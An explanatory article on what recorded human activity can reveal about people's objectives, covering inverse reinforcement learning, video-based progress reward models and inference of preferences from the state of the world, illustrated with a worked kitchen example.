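# What recorded human activity can and cannot reveal about human objectives

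## What a recording contains and what counts as an objective

Inferring objectives from recorded activity means working out what people are trying to do from a record of what they did. An objective is whatever a person is trying to bring about, preserve or avoid, including how they want it done. Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from purchases, as do biologists when they ask what an animal is trying to do. The problem has become pressing in robotics because developers now train robots on video of people at work. In *RoboCap-10k*, Hughes, Ali and colleagues (2026) released 10,000 hours of video from paid shifts, and *HumanNet* (2026) describes a corpus of a million hours. Some developers only want the robot to move as people move. Others want it to learn what the people were trying to achieve, which has to be inferred because the footage doesn't contain it.

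In a clip of about twenty seconds, Alice carries a pot of pasta from the stove to the sink, walks around a rug on the way, and drains the pot. The clip ends with pasta in a colander and a dry counter. Alice is the demonstrator, meaning the person in the recording, whether or not she intends to teach anyone. The final state is the state of everything in the kitchen at the last frame, including the colander and the counter. Almost anyone who watches the clip will conclude that Alice wanted to drain the pasta. It is less clear whether she also wanted to keep the rug clean, and whether she wanted the counter dry or it just happened to stay dry.

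### What the camera catches and what it misses

A video is a series of partial views of the world over time. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning from video, points out that these views capture how objects move, how contact unfolds and how a scene changes. An observer can recover the path of the pot, the detour and the order of events from Alice's clip. Much of what the clip shows depends on where the camera is. A camera on Alice's head has a close view of her hands and captures the rug only when she looks down. A camera on the wall captures the whole detour, but *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026), another survey, notes that third-person footage shows fine contacts poorly and that things often block the view of them.

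The frames don't label the demonstrator's actions, such as tightening a grip or stepping left at a given moment. An observer has to infer them from how things look before and after. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum, use the example of a film of two pilots. It is easy to miss one pilot nudging the controls or nodding to the other. If an attacker hits one of them and that pilot hits back by reflex, software that labels the blow as an ordinary action treats the reflex as evidence of the pilot's values. Alice's step round the rug raises the same problem, because she may have decided on it or done it out of habit.

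The RoboCap recordings also include no sound and no touch or force measurements. Software estimates the hand positions, and its errors are largest when a tight grasp hides the fingers. Such a recording would leave out the pot's weight and the voice from the next room telling Alice to mind the rug.

Recordings contain even less evidence of people's beliefs and options. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Similarly, an observer who wrongly assumes a person could have taken an action may conclude that they strongly wanted to avoid it. If a stair gate just out of shot blocks the direct route across the rug, Alice's detour is no evidence of how she feels about rugs.

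A clip also covers only a limited period. The median clip in RoboCap-10k lasts 17.8 seconds, and 90% last less than 48.2 seconds. Its annotators cut idle time and transit between work points. A corpus built on those rules might well omit Alice's walk, including the rug, and keep only the draining. Even without those cuts, the clip would not show whether she wiped the counter a minute earlier or who will eat the pasta.

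Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCOIN*, try to record some of what is missing. They start from the complaint that ordinary footage shows what happened and leaves out why, and they treat intent as a hidden state z that lies between what a person observes, o, and what the person does, a. Anyone who models action from observation alone is averaging over that state:

p(a | o) = ∫ p(a | o, z) p(z | o) dz

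Wu and colleagues' 12,500 hours of recordings add stand-ins for z. All include gaze (mostly estimated from the video by software), 2,500 include muscle signals from the forearms, and 500 include brain signals from the scalp. They call these signals lossy and their premise untested, since intent may add nothing to the observation if a good model can predict gaze from the scene alone. Even if the premise holds, the signals mostly reflect intent from moment to moment, such as which object the hand will reach for next and how heavy the person expects it to be. A glance at the rug would suggest that Alice noticed it, but not whether she cared about the rug or was afraid of tripping.

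### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical setting for these questions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP as a list of six things, (S, A, τ, μ₀, R, γ), and each has a counterpart in Alice's kitchen.

S is the set of states, each a full description of the kitchen at an instant, including where Alice and the pot are, how hot the water is, and whether the counter is wet. A is the set of actions she can take. The transition function τ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, such as the chance that a tilted pot spills. The initial distribution μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The reward function R represents the objective. It assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step, where s is the state before the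 action a and s′ is the state after it. A positive number for the step that puts the pasta in the colander represents wanting it drained, and a negative number for dripping on the rug represents wanting to avoid that.

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and its total worth is

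G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Suppose drained pasta is worth 10 to Alice and γ is 0.95 per step. At the stove, eight steps from that reward, she values it at 10 × 0.95⁸, or about 6.6. A two-step detour lowers this to about 6.0, which is a small waste if nothing else matters to her.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Alice's policy covers what she would do in every state of the kitchen, including states that never came up. The clip shows some views of one stretch of one trajectory.

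Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs the other way: given the behaviour, find the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its first formal statement in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for a demonstrator who behaves optimally. Much later work puts it as an application of Bayes' rule:

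P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) P(R)

The term on the left is how credible a reward function is after the observer has seen the behaviour, and the prior, P(R), is how credible it was before. The likelihood, P(behaviour | R), is the probability that a person with that reward function would have behaved as Alice did. In Steinhardt and Evans's version, it is the product, over time steps, of the probability of each action given the state in which it was taken. This formula needs more than a video supplies, because its input is a clean list of states and actions and it assumes that the workings of the environment are known.

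The likelihood also needs a model of how people turn wants into acts. Ng and Russell's optimal demonstrator is one such model, and it is a harsh one, since a single slip rules out the true reward function. The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, which makes costly mistakes rare and cheap ones common:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a′))

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected value of taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and the sum runs over every available action a′. A higher β means a more reliable demonstrator. The model is still commonly used, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it as standard.

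A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Alice's route counts as a single action. Under one hypothesis, only the drained pasta matters to her, so crossing the rug is worth 6.6 and going round it 6.0. Under the other, she also minds taking the pot over the rug, which carries an immediate penalty of 3, so crossing is worth only 3.6. An observer considers the two hypotheses equally likely, then sees her go round.

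| β | Chance of the detour if only pasta matters | Chance of the detour if the rug matters too | Resulting belief that the rug matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 56% | 54% |
| 1 | 34% | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | 4% | nearly 100% | 96% |

Alice does the same thing every time, but the observer's belief ranges from close to 50% to near certainty depending on how reliable the observer assumes she is. The stair gate is a constraint, meaning a limit on what the demonstrator could do or would allow herself to do. If it leaves Alice no other route, the detour has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the observer's belief stays at 50%.

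Bayesian IRL can easily accommodate different models of the demonstrator because, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes, each model produces a different likelihood. Choosing the right model is harder. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and related fields. Even with a correct model, more than one reward function would fit the same behaviour.

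### Three meanings of "what Alice wants"

A reward function can represent almost any kind of wanting, so the mathematics doesn't determine what an observer is looking for. There are at least three possible targets, and researchers are often imprecise about which one they mean.

The most immediate objective is the goal of the current task, such as getting the water out of the pasta. The captions in RoboCap-10k, written by the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash, are meant to describe this kind of goal. A typical one reads "Cleans a small container using a folded paper towel". Hughes and colleagues describe the caption for a whole clip as its "global intent", using "intent" much more broadly than Wu and colleagues, who mean a momentary state.

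People also have standing preferences about how things are done. Alice may want drips kept off the rug and hot pots kept off the counter. She would have the same preferences when making soup or handling a tin of paint, and they may matter more to her than any one pot of pasta.

Her ultimate ends, the things she wants for their own sake, are further off. Draining the pasta is presumably an instrumental subgoal, something she wants for what it leads to. That might be dinner with friends or a cook's wages, and she would want the wages for something else in turn. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar spectrum for AI systems that learn what a person wants. At the narrow end, the system learns the subgoals and instrumental values the person is pursuing, such as scheduling an appointment. At the ambitious end, it learns the person's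 preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow, and it might choose radically different subgoals to do so. Steinhardt and Evans have the ambitious end in mind when they discuss IRL as a way for machines to learn human values.

An inference can identify one kind of objective correctly and miss another. A robot that has learned only the task's goal may carry a dripping pot over the rug. If it has also learned Alice's standing preferences, it can handle tonight's pasta properly but still not know whether to make it if the guests cancel.

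### Copying Alice and inferring her objective

Much of robot learning uses imitation learning, which aims for a policy that behaves as the demonstrator does and doesn't require understanding the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate accept that when IRL is used only for imitation, the reward function it produces need not match the person's true intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. A robot with much the same body as Alice, using the same pot in the same kitchen, would probably do well by copying her.

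A model that reproduces recorded behaviour can fail when the setting changes. If someone moves the rug a metre to the left, a robot that has memorised Alice's path may walk over it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call mimicking or predicting behaviour a perfectly reasonable aim, but give transfer to new settings as one reason to want the reward function itself. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, but it will also predict that the person carries on with the task when offered a short cut to the goal.

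Robot bodies also differ from human ones. Human video contains no robot commands, and *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that it leaves the robot's control problem underspecified. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* adds that different human motions can map to the same robot command, and that some have no feasible robot version. As a remedy, it describes training on the intent of the interaction and its effects on objects, with less weight on literal motion. So developers who only want a robot to copy people may still need a view of the objective. The same is true when a robot can do things a person can't. A robot with a very long arm could pass the pot over the rug without stepping on it. That would suit Alice if she was afraid of tripping, but it would be wrong if she was worried about drips.

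A theory of what someone values can predict their behavior accurately under changed conditions and still be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well across a wide range of circumstances, but it may be false, and they would expect an assistant that cared about Bob's values not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. It would be a different mistake for an assistant to adopt a person's objective wholesale. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a robot can learn that people want coffee by watching them in the morning, but that it should aim to get coffee for them rather than want coffee itself.

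People hold four views about what such watching can establish. Some think outcomes show goals, so Alice wanted the pasta in the colander. Others look for evidence of what she values in her choices along the way and in the state she leaves behind, including the unmarked rug. More sceptical observers think no amount of behaviour can establish a person's goals by itself, because the observer must always bring assumptions about the person. Still others think choices express more than preferences. Alice may, for example, go round the rug because of a promise or a house rule. All four groups can agree that she drained the pasta on purpose. They disagree about whether the manner of doing a task is part of the objective, what to infer from the things Alice never does, how to tell a goal from a habit, and whether a short clip shows an end or only a step towards one. They also disagree about how far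 to trust staged or selected footage, and how much knowledge from outside the recording an observer may use.

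## The view that the outcome shows the goal

Researchers who learn rewards from video mostly start from the idea that people act in order to change things, so the change they bring about is good evidence of what they wanted. Very few of the ways Alice could have spent twenty seconds in her kitchen end with drained pasta in a colander, so someone moving at random would almost never produce that result. Someone who wanted drained pasta would produce it nearly every time, by one route or another. The end of the clip is therefore evidence for that goal over most other goals, even for an observer who doesn't know why Alice walked the way she did.

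The change is also one of the easier things to film, since the pasta is in plain view at the end, and it means the same thing for a robot as for a person. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, state this as a formal assumption. They model the person and the robot as two decision processes with the same states and reward function but different actions and transition probabilities. A robot with a suction cup can't copy Alice's grip on the handles, but a reward for getting pasta into the colander applies to it just as well.

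### What young children take from a demonstration

Psychologists have found that children also give priority to goals when they copy adults. Bekkering, Wohlschläger and Gattis (2000), in *Imitation of Gestures in Children Is Goal-Directed*, asked preschool children to copy an adult who touched one ear, sometimes with the hand on that side and sometimes by reaching across the body. The children usually touched the correct ear, but when the adult had reached across, they often used the nearer hand instead. They made far fewer of these mistakes when the adult only ever touched one ear, so that they didn't have to choose between ears. Similarly, when the adult's hands covered dots on a table, children tended to reach for the correct dot with the wrong hand, but they copied the hand more faithfully when the adult made the same movements with no dots there. The researchers concluded that children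 break a movement down into goals and give priority to the object. On this reading, a gesture can also be a goal, but children tend to give it less priority when there is an object to reach.

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested whether 18-month-olds would repeat what an adult did or what the adult was trying to do. With one toy, a small dumbbell that could be pulled apart, the adult pulled at the ends and let a hand slip off, so the children never saw it separate. They still pulled it apart about as often as children who had watched the adult succeed. In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same movements, and children who watched it were much less likely to pull the dumbbell apart.

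Meltzoff's toddlers worked out the goal, but they can't have got it from the final state, because the dumbbell was still in one piece. They must have used the movement, and probably some understanding of people as well, since the device's movements didn't have the same effect. This is good evidence that behaviour reveals goals but weaker evidence that outcomes do, and most of the methods below depend on outcomes.

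### Comparing a robot's video with a person's

Chen, Nair and Finn turned the idea into a working reward with the Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), which estimates whether two videos show the same task. Their human footage came from Something-Something-V2, which has 220,837 short clips of people performing 174 basic actions, such as closing something or pushing something from left to right. They used clips of up to 15 of these actions and added a much smaller set of robot videos, 120 for each of three simulated tasks.

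For each training step, the software draws a video d, a second video d′ with the same task label, and a third video d″ with a different label. Any of them may show a person or a robot. A fixed video encoder converts each one into a list of numbers, and a small neural network takes two of these lists and outputs a similarity score R between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to raise

log R(d, d′) + log(1 − R(d, d″))

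The network is trained to score matching pairs of videos 1 and mismatched pairs 0. A matching pair may show a person in a living room and a robot arm at a bench, so the network has to rely on what the two videos share rather than on backgrounds or hands. What they share is mostly what happens to the objects.

A robot that used DVD to drain pasta would start with Alice's clip as its example. A separate model would predict a short video showing the result of each of many possible action sequences. DVD would score each predicted video against Alice's, and the robot would carry out the highest-scoring sequence. Nobody would have to define "drained" or translate Alice's movements into robot commands.

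Adding human videos raised success by about 20 percentage points on average in simulated scenes that the system had not trained on. On unfamiliar tasks, success was 33% with robot videos alone, 55% with added human clips of nine tasks, and 46% with clips of twelve. Chen and colleagues also tested a real robot arm in a new setting. With human clips of six tasks, it closed a toy kitchen door in 13 of 20 trials and pushed a tissue box in a direction it had not trained on in 14 of 20. With robot videos alone, the best results were 5 of 20 for the door and 8 of 20 for the box, while random actions succeeded in 5 of 20 trials on each task. These gains are large, but the tasks did not require fine handling.

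The labels determine what DVD treats as the same task. If a dataset gives careful and careless draining the same label, training pushes the network to score them alike.

### Scoring each frame by its place in the clip

DVD gives a single score to a whole video clip. A robot that learns by trial and error benefits from more frequent feedback, and much recent work therefore uses progress reward models, which score how far along a task is at each moment. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these models and reports that the most common automatic source of labels is time. Developers treat later frames of a successful clip as closer to completion. In the simplest version, frame t of a clip with T frames gets the label t/T.

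Suppose Alice's clip lasts exactly 20 seconds. The last column of the table shows what the labels would be if she had stopped for five seconds at the edge of the rug to answer the voice from the next room.

| Time in the original clip | What the frame shows | Label | Label with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Pot on the stove | 0 | 0 |
| 5 s | Alice at the edge of the rug | 0.25 | 0.20, rising to 0.40 as she stands there |
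| 8 s | Alice past the rug | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 10 s | Pot at the sink | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 16 s | Most of the water gone | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 20 s | Pasta in the colander | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer then trains a neural network f to predict the label from the video so far, o, and a description of the task, l. If training minimises squared error, the best possible prediction is an average:

f(o, l) = E[t/T | o, l]

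The defence of the method rests largely on this average. The label that puts Alice at 40% done when she gets past the rug is crude. But in thousands of clips of people draining pasta, a full pot on a stove will mostly appear early and a full colander late, whatever pauses and detours individuals make. Averaging therefore produces a sensible ordering, provided the pauses and detours differ from person to person. It doesn't remove the ones people share, so if everyone stands and waits for the water to boil, the method will count the waiting as progress.

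One possible reward is the change in these scores from one step to the next, f(oₜ₊₁, l) − f(oₜ, l). Over a whole run, the changes add up to the final score minus the first, so a robot gains nothing by carrying the pot back and forth. The long-armed robot that passes the pot over the rug would get the same total as Alice, so the reward works for a different body but does not depend on whether the pot passes over the rug.

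Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) trained a reward model of this kind on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot and from people, including kitchen footage. They applied the t/T label only to expert recordings, because a failed attempt has no obvious end point. To make use of failures, they also trained the model to pick which of two videos shows the task done better. Some of the bad examples are good clips played partly backwards, with labels that fall as the clip rewinds.

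### Asking a general model to judge progress

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method that produces progress scores without training a reward model. It uses a general vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. The software picks 30 frames from a video, gives the model the first frame and the task description, and then presents the frames in random order. The model assigns each frame a completion percentage, with its earlier answers included in its input. *ROVER* (2025) reproduces the prompt, which also instructs the model to give a negative percentage if a frame shows less progress than the starting scene.

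Shuffling the frames is essential because when Ma and colleagues gave the model frames in their original order, it tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed. When the frames are shuffled, the model has to infer from their content that a full colander comes after a full pot. A developer can also put examples in the prompt, made of shuffled frames from another video with their t/T labels. Ma and colleagues found that examples from a video of a person doing the task improved the scores for robot videos.

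To grade the scores, they introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the true order of the frames. For n frames with no ties,

VOC = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between a frame's place in the clip and its place when sorted by score. Take five frames from Alice's clip: the pot on the stove, the near side of the rug, the far side of the rug, the pot at the sink and the full colander. A model that swaps the two rug frames and gets the rest right has gaps of 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its VOC is 0.9. A perfect order gives 1 and a reversed order gives −1.

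GVL's average VOC was 0.74 on one large set of robot demonstrations. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, its median VOC was 0.12, which rose to 0.37 with one worked example from the same task. Ma and colleagues also treat a low VOC as a sign that an attempt failed or that the camera was badly placed. In simulated tasks, using VOC this way separated successes from failures with 71% accuracy, or 75% with one example.

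VOC's weakness is that it measures agreement with the clock, so a stopwatch would score 1 on every clip. It is informative about progress only if the video showed steady progress and the model had no easier way to recover the order of the frames.

### What the methods now achieve

The scores have improved a great deal since GVL. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, noticed that open vision-language models are bad at producing well-judged numbers and stopped asking for them. They give the model the video so far, along with a statement that it completes the task, and measure how probable the model makes the answer "True". They compared this with GVL and Robometer on real robot recordings:

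| Method | VOC on successful attempts | Matching videos to instructions (chance = 0.05) | Telling success from failure (chance = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | not reported | 0.728 |
| TOPReward, with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.942 | 0.420 | 0.939 |
| Robometer | 0.858 | 0.149 | 0.930 |

The last column is roughly the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. The middle column comes from scoring 20 videos against 20 instructions, and gives the share of the score that goes to the correct pairs. Robometer puts frames in order almost as well as TOPReward does but is much worse at telling one instruction from another. This supports Chen and colleagues' warning that a model could earn a high VOC while ignoring the instruction. None of these figures measures agreement with human judges about how well someone did a task, which researchers test separately.

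Better scores have also produced robots that succeed more often. In policy-learning experiments, Liang and colleagues report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those achieved with the best alternative reward models. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a gain doesn't show that a reward tracks progress faithfully, since the result also depends on how the robot explores and how its policy is designed.

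The most direct evidence for the outcome view is in *Learning from Failure* (2026), where Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a sense of progress learned largely from people helps a robot choose better actions. They pretrained three models on about a million samples of human video: a policy, a dynamics model that predicts what an action will lead to, and a value model. The value label for a successful clip is γ^(T−t), where γ is the discount rate, so later frames get higher values. When the robot fails at a task, the software proposes other actions, predicts where each would lead, and keeps the one with the highest predicted value as a training example.

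Across seven tasks and two robots, average success rose from 40% to 81%. To check the rankings, Chen and colleagues returned a robot to 30 states from failed attempts and tried the actions that the models ranked highest, in the middle and lowest. The robot recovered 19 times with the highest-ranked actions, 10 times with the middle ones and once with the lowest. The researchers also tested a version with all three models pretrained on robot data, then replaced only the dynamics and value models with the ones pretrained on human video. Average success on five tasks rose from 61% to 69%. This modest gain comes from what the models learned about consequences and progress from human video, since the policy's pretraining stayed the same.

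Successful transfer between bodies can't by itself show that the outcome was what mattered. Besides human video, the models trained on the robots' own attempts, and during the improvement rounds people labelled each attempt a success or a failure. Motions can also transfer between bodies. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained a policy on the hand and wrist motions in 20,854 hours of human video. This raised average success by 54% on a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom, and the policy also transferred to robots with simpler hands.

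### The assumptions behind the scores

Using t/T as a label assumes that later frames are better. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* gives two ordinary exceptions: a pause adds time without advancing the task, and recovering from a mistake may mean undoing earlier steps. In the table above, the label rises by 0.20 while Alice stands still. Her pause also changes the label on the pot's arrival at the sink, though nothing about the pot is different.

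In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) address this by having annotators divide each recording into stages, such as grasping a bottle, scanning it and putting it away. Each stage is worth a fixed share of the total, and the label rises evenly within it. Annotators also mark errors, such as a dropped bottle, and the label falls while an error lasts. If Alice's stages were carrying and draining, a pause at the rug would no longer affect the label for reaching the sink. This is an improvement, but somebody has to decide what the stages are and what counts as an error. The method therefore relies on the annotators already knowing the goal, rather than recovering it from the footage.

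The methods also assume that the clip ends where the person wanted it to. If Alice's recording ran on for five seconds while she dried her hands, the drained pasta would get 0.8 and the dry hands would get 1. Liang and colleagues found recordings that ran on like this and inspected ten from each source to estimate where the task ended. When a dataset has no task descriptions, Ma and colleagues use the last frame as the goal. Alice's goal would then include the dry counter and wherever she happened to put the empty pot. The assumption is safer when collectors keep only successful attempts, but it would fail on Meltzoff's demonstrations, where the last frame shows an intact dumbbell.

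Finally, the goal has to be visible. Ma and colleagues tested the use of GVL's scores in training on seven real tasks, and on two of them the overhead camera couldn't show progress clearly. Using the scores made the robot worse at both. It opened a drawer 4 times in 10 instead of 6, and its performance score for removing gears fell from 7 to 4.67. Ma and colleagues also expect trouble with wiping and stirring, where the frames have no unique order. Draining pasta is an easier case, although it would be hard to tell on camera whether the pasta was cooked through.

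In most of these systems, somebody also names the goal. DVD trains on task labels, while Robometer and TOPReward take a written instruction. The systems then learn from footage what success at a named task looks like, and the results suggest that they can learn this fairly well from outcomes. Working out what Alice wanted from an unlabelled clip is harder, because there is no instruction such as "drain the pasta" to rule out most of the other possible goals.

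## The view that choices and the state people leave behind show what they value

An instruction such as "drain the pasta" covers the one thing Alice changed but leaves out everything she kept as it was, including the clean rug. Researchers who look for values as well as goals treat those unchanged things as evidence. Alice has used this kitchen for years and could have spoiled the rug many times, so if it is still clean, she has probably been taking care of it.

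Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. They observe that by the time a robot arrives, the people who live in a place have already shaped it to suit themselves. In their main example, a woman also called Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. If the robot's reward covers only the door, it will break the vase. But Alice has been walking around this room, and relatively few ways of doing so would have left the vase intact, so the robot can infer that she cares about it.

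Inferring preferences from the state people leave behind is attractive because people tend to forget to mention preferences that the world already satisfies. One common remedy is to penalise a robot for side effects, meaning changes it causes while pursuing its goal that are not part of the goal. This penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome.

Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, compare inferring what people value from the state they leave behind to walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Most visitors have never been in that situation, but they know not to knock it down, because somebody must have put a lot of effort into it. A carpet doesn't show whether the person who used the room liked walking on it, because it would look the same either way. Lindner and Shah say the only consistent explanation for an unbroken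 vase is that the person cared about it. That is too strong, because the person may have been lucky or had no reason to go near it. The algorithm works with probabilities instead of treating this explanation as certain.

### From one state to many possible pasts

Shah and colleagues call the algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It describes each state s by a list of features, f(s), such as the number of broken vases. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

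R(s) = θ · f(s)

and the weights θ are what the algorithm has to find. A large negative weight on broken vases means that Alice strongly wants to avoid breaking them. To connect the weights to behaviour, Shah and colleagues assume that her policy, π(a | s, θ), is Boltzmann-rational with β set to 1. The only change from the earlier formula is that Q now allows for equally noisy choices at later steps.

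Let ξ be a trajectory that began T steps ago in state s₋T and ended in the state the robot finds, s₀. With τ as the transition function, its probability is

p(ξ | θ) = p(s₋T) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) τ(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

In ordinary IRL the observer sees the whole of ξ. Here the observer sees only the last state, and so has to add up all the pasts that could have led to it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(ξ | θ), over every ξ that ends in s₀

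RLSP searches for the weights that make s₀ most probable by starting from a guess and repeatedly moving uphill. The direction comes from a standard rule of calculus, ∇p = p ∇ln p:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ ∇p(ξ | θ) / p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(ξ | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(ξ | θ)

The final term, ∇ ln p(ξ | θ), is the gradient that ordinary IRL would use if that past had been recorded. The term before it is the probability of that past, given the observed state and the current guess of θ. So the RLSP gradient is an average of IRL gradients, weighted by those probabilities. When actions have predictable effects, each IRL gradient is the features in that past minus the features that a person with weights θ would collect on average from the same start.

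### A clean rug and no video

Suppose nobody filmed Alice in the kitchen. A visitor later finds pasta in the colander and a clean rug. Either Alice went round the rug, or she carried the pot across it without a drip. Assume that a pot this full drips in four crossings out of five. As in the earlier calculation with β = 1, the probability that she takes the detour is 34% if she cares only about the pasta and 91% if she also cares about the rug.

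| Possible past | Probability if only pasta matters | Probability if the rug matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Alice went round the rug | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Alice crossed it and nothing dripped | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Either one, leaving a clean rug | 0.47 | 0.93 |

If the visitor began with even odds, the belief that the rug matters rises to 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.47), or 66%. Watching Alice take the detour would have raised it to 73%. The clean rug is weaker evidence because Alice might have crossed it without dripping, and its strength depends on how often pots drip as well as on Alice. If a pot dripped in only one crossing out of 20, the clean rug would raise the belief to 51%. With the messier pot and five separate trips, a clean rug would raise it to 97%, if nobody washes the rug.

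The gradient gives the same direction. Start with a weight of 0 on carrying the pot over the rug. A person with that weight crosses 66% of the time. IRL applied to the detour gives 0 − 0.66, or −0.66, and IRL applied to the lucky crossing gives 1 − 0.66, or 0.34. Since the rug is clean, the detour has a probability of 0.34 / 0.47, or 72%, and the crossing has 28%. The average is

0.72 × (−0.66) + 0.28 × 0.34 = −0.38

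so the weight moves below zero, towards the hypothesis that Alice minds. Left alone, it would keep falling, because a clean rug becomes more likely the more she minds. Shah and colleagues use a prior that favours small weights, which stops this.

### Five simulated rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. The robot receives a specified reward that usually leaves out something Alice wants. The software adds the reward RLSP infers, and the researchers tune the balance between the two. They compared this method with three alternatives: following the specified reward alone, penalising any departure from the features the robot found on arrival, and relative reachability, which penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. In the results below, RLSP is given Alice's starting point.

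| Room | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy version | succeeds | needs a small penalty | needs a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard version | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
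| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the vase room, RLSP gives broken vases a negative weight. It also mistakenly gives carpets a small positive weight, because most paths to Alice's door happen to cross them. The next room adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoids any change breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, since no preference about it would help explain what the robot found.

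The apple room has no specified reward. Alice's basket was empty at the start and now holds two apples. RLSP infers that apples belong in the basket, and the robot goes on picking them. The state people leave behind can therefore reveal something to do as well as things to leave alone.

In the battery room, Alice started with two batteries and has put one in the train, which needs a new one every ten steps. The specified reward includes the running train in the easy version, but only the purple door in the hard one. Both penalty methods treat using up a battery as a harm. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she doesn't want batteries, because the evidence hardly distinguishes these two motives. The error was harmless in the test, but a robot with that belief would have a reason to get rid of the spare batteries.

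Shah and colleagues built the rooms to demonstrate the method's properties, wrote the features by hand, and gave RLSP a perfect model of how each room works. The tests are therefore good evidence that the inference is possible in principle, but weak evidence about whether it would work in real homes.

### A vase that was never at risk

RLSP fails in the last room because the vase is nowhere near Alice's route. She walks from the bottom left corner to a black door, while the vase is on the robot's way to a purple door. In every reasonable past, Alice leaves the vase intact whether or not she cares about it. The probability of the observed state therefore barely depends on the weight on broken vases, so the weight stays near zero and the robot breaks the vase.

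The result reverses if RLSP treats every starting state as equally likely. Some possible pasts then begin at the purple door, from which the shortest path to the black door runs over the vase. In those pasts, someone who didn't care about the vase would probably have broken it. The intact vase is therefore evidence that the person cared about it, so the robot goes around it.

Shah and colleagues find it counterintuitive that RLSP can do better with less information about the starting state, and explain that a known start makes it overfit to the few pasts that remain possible. However, if Alice did start in the corner, the intact vase is not evidence of what she values, and a robot that spares it is right by luck. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) takes this view and uses the same room as an example of something an algorithm should not learn.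 The case should be less common in a home where Alice has lived for years, because she will have walked most of the routes, but the problem remains for anything she never had a chance to damage.

In the other rooms, the robot behaves much the same when it doesn't know the starting state. It infers a smaller penalty for broken vases, since Alice never went near one in many of the additional possible pasts, and it no longer wrongly infers a liking for carpets. It also gives less weight to apples in the basket, because one or two may have been there already.

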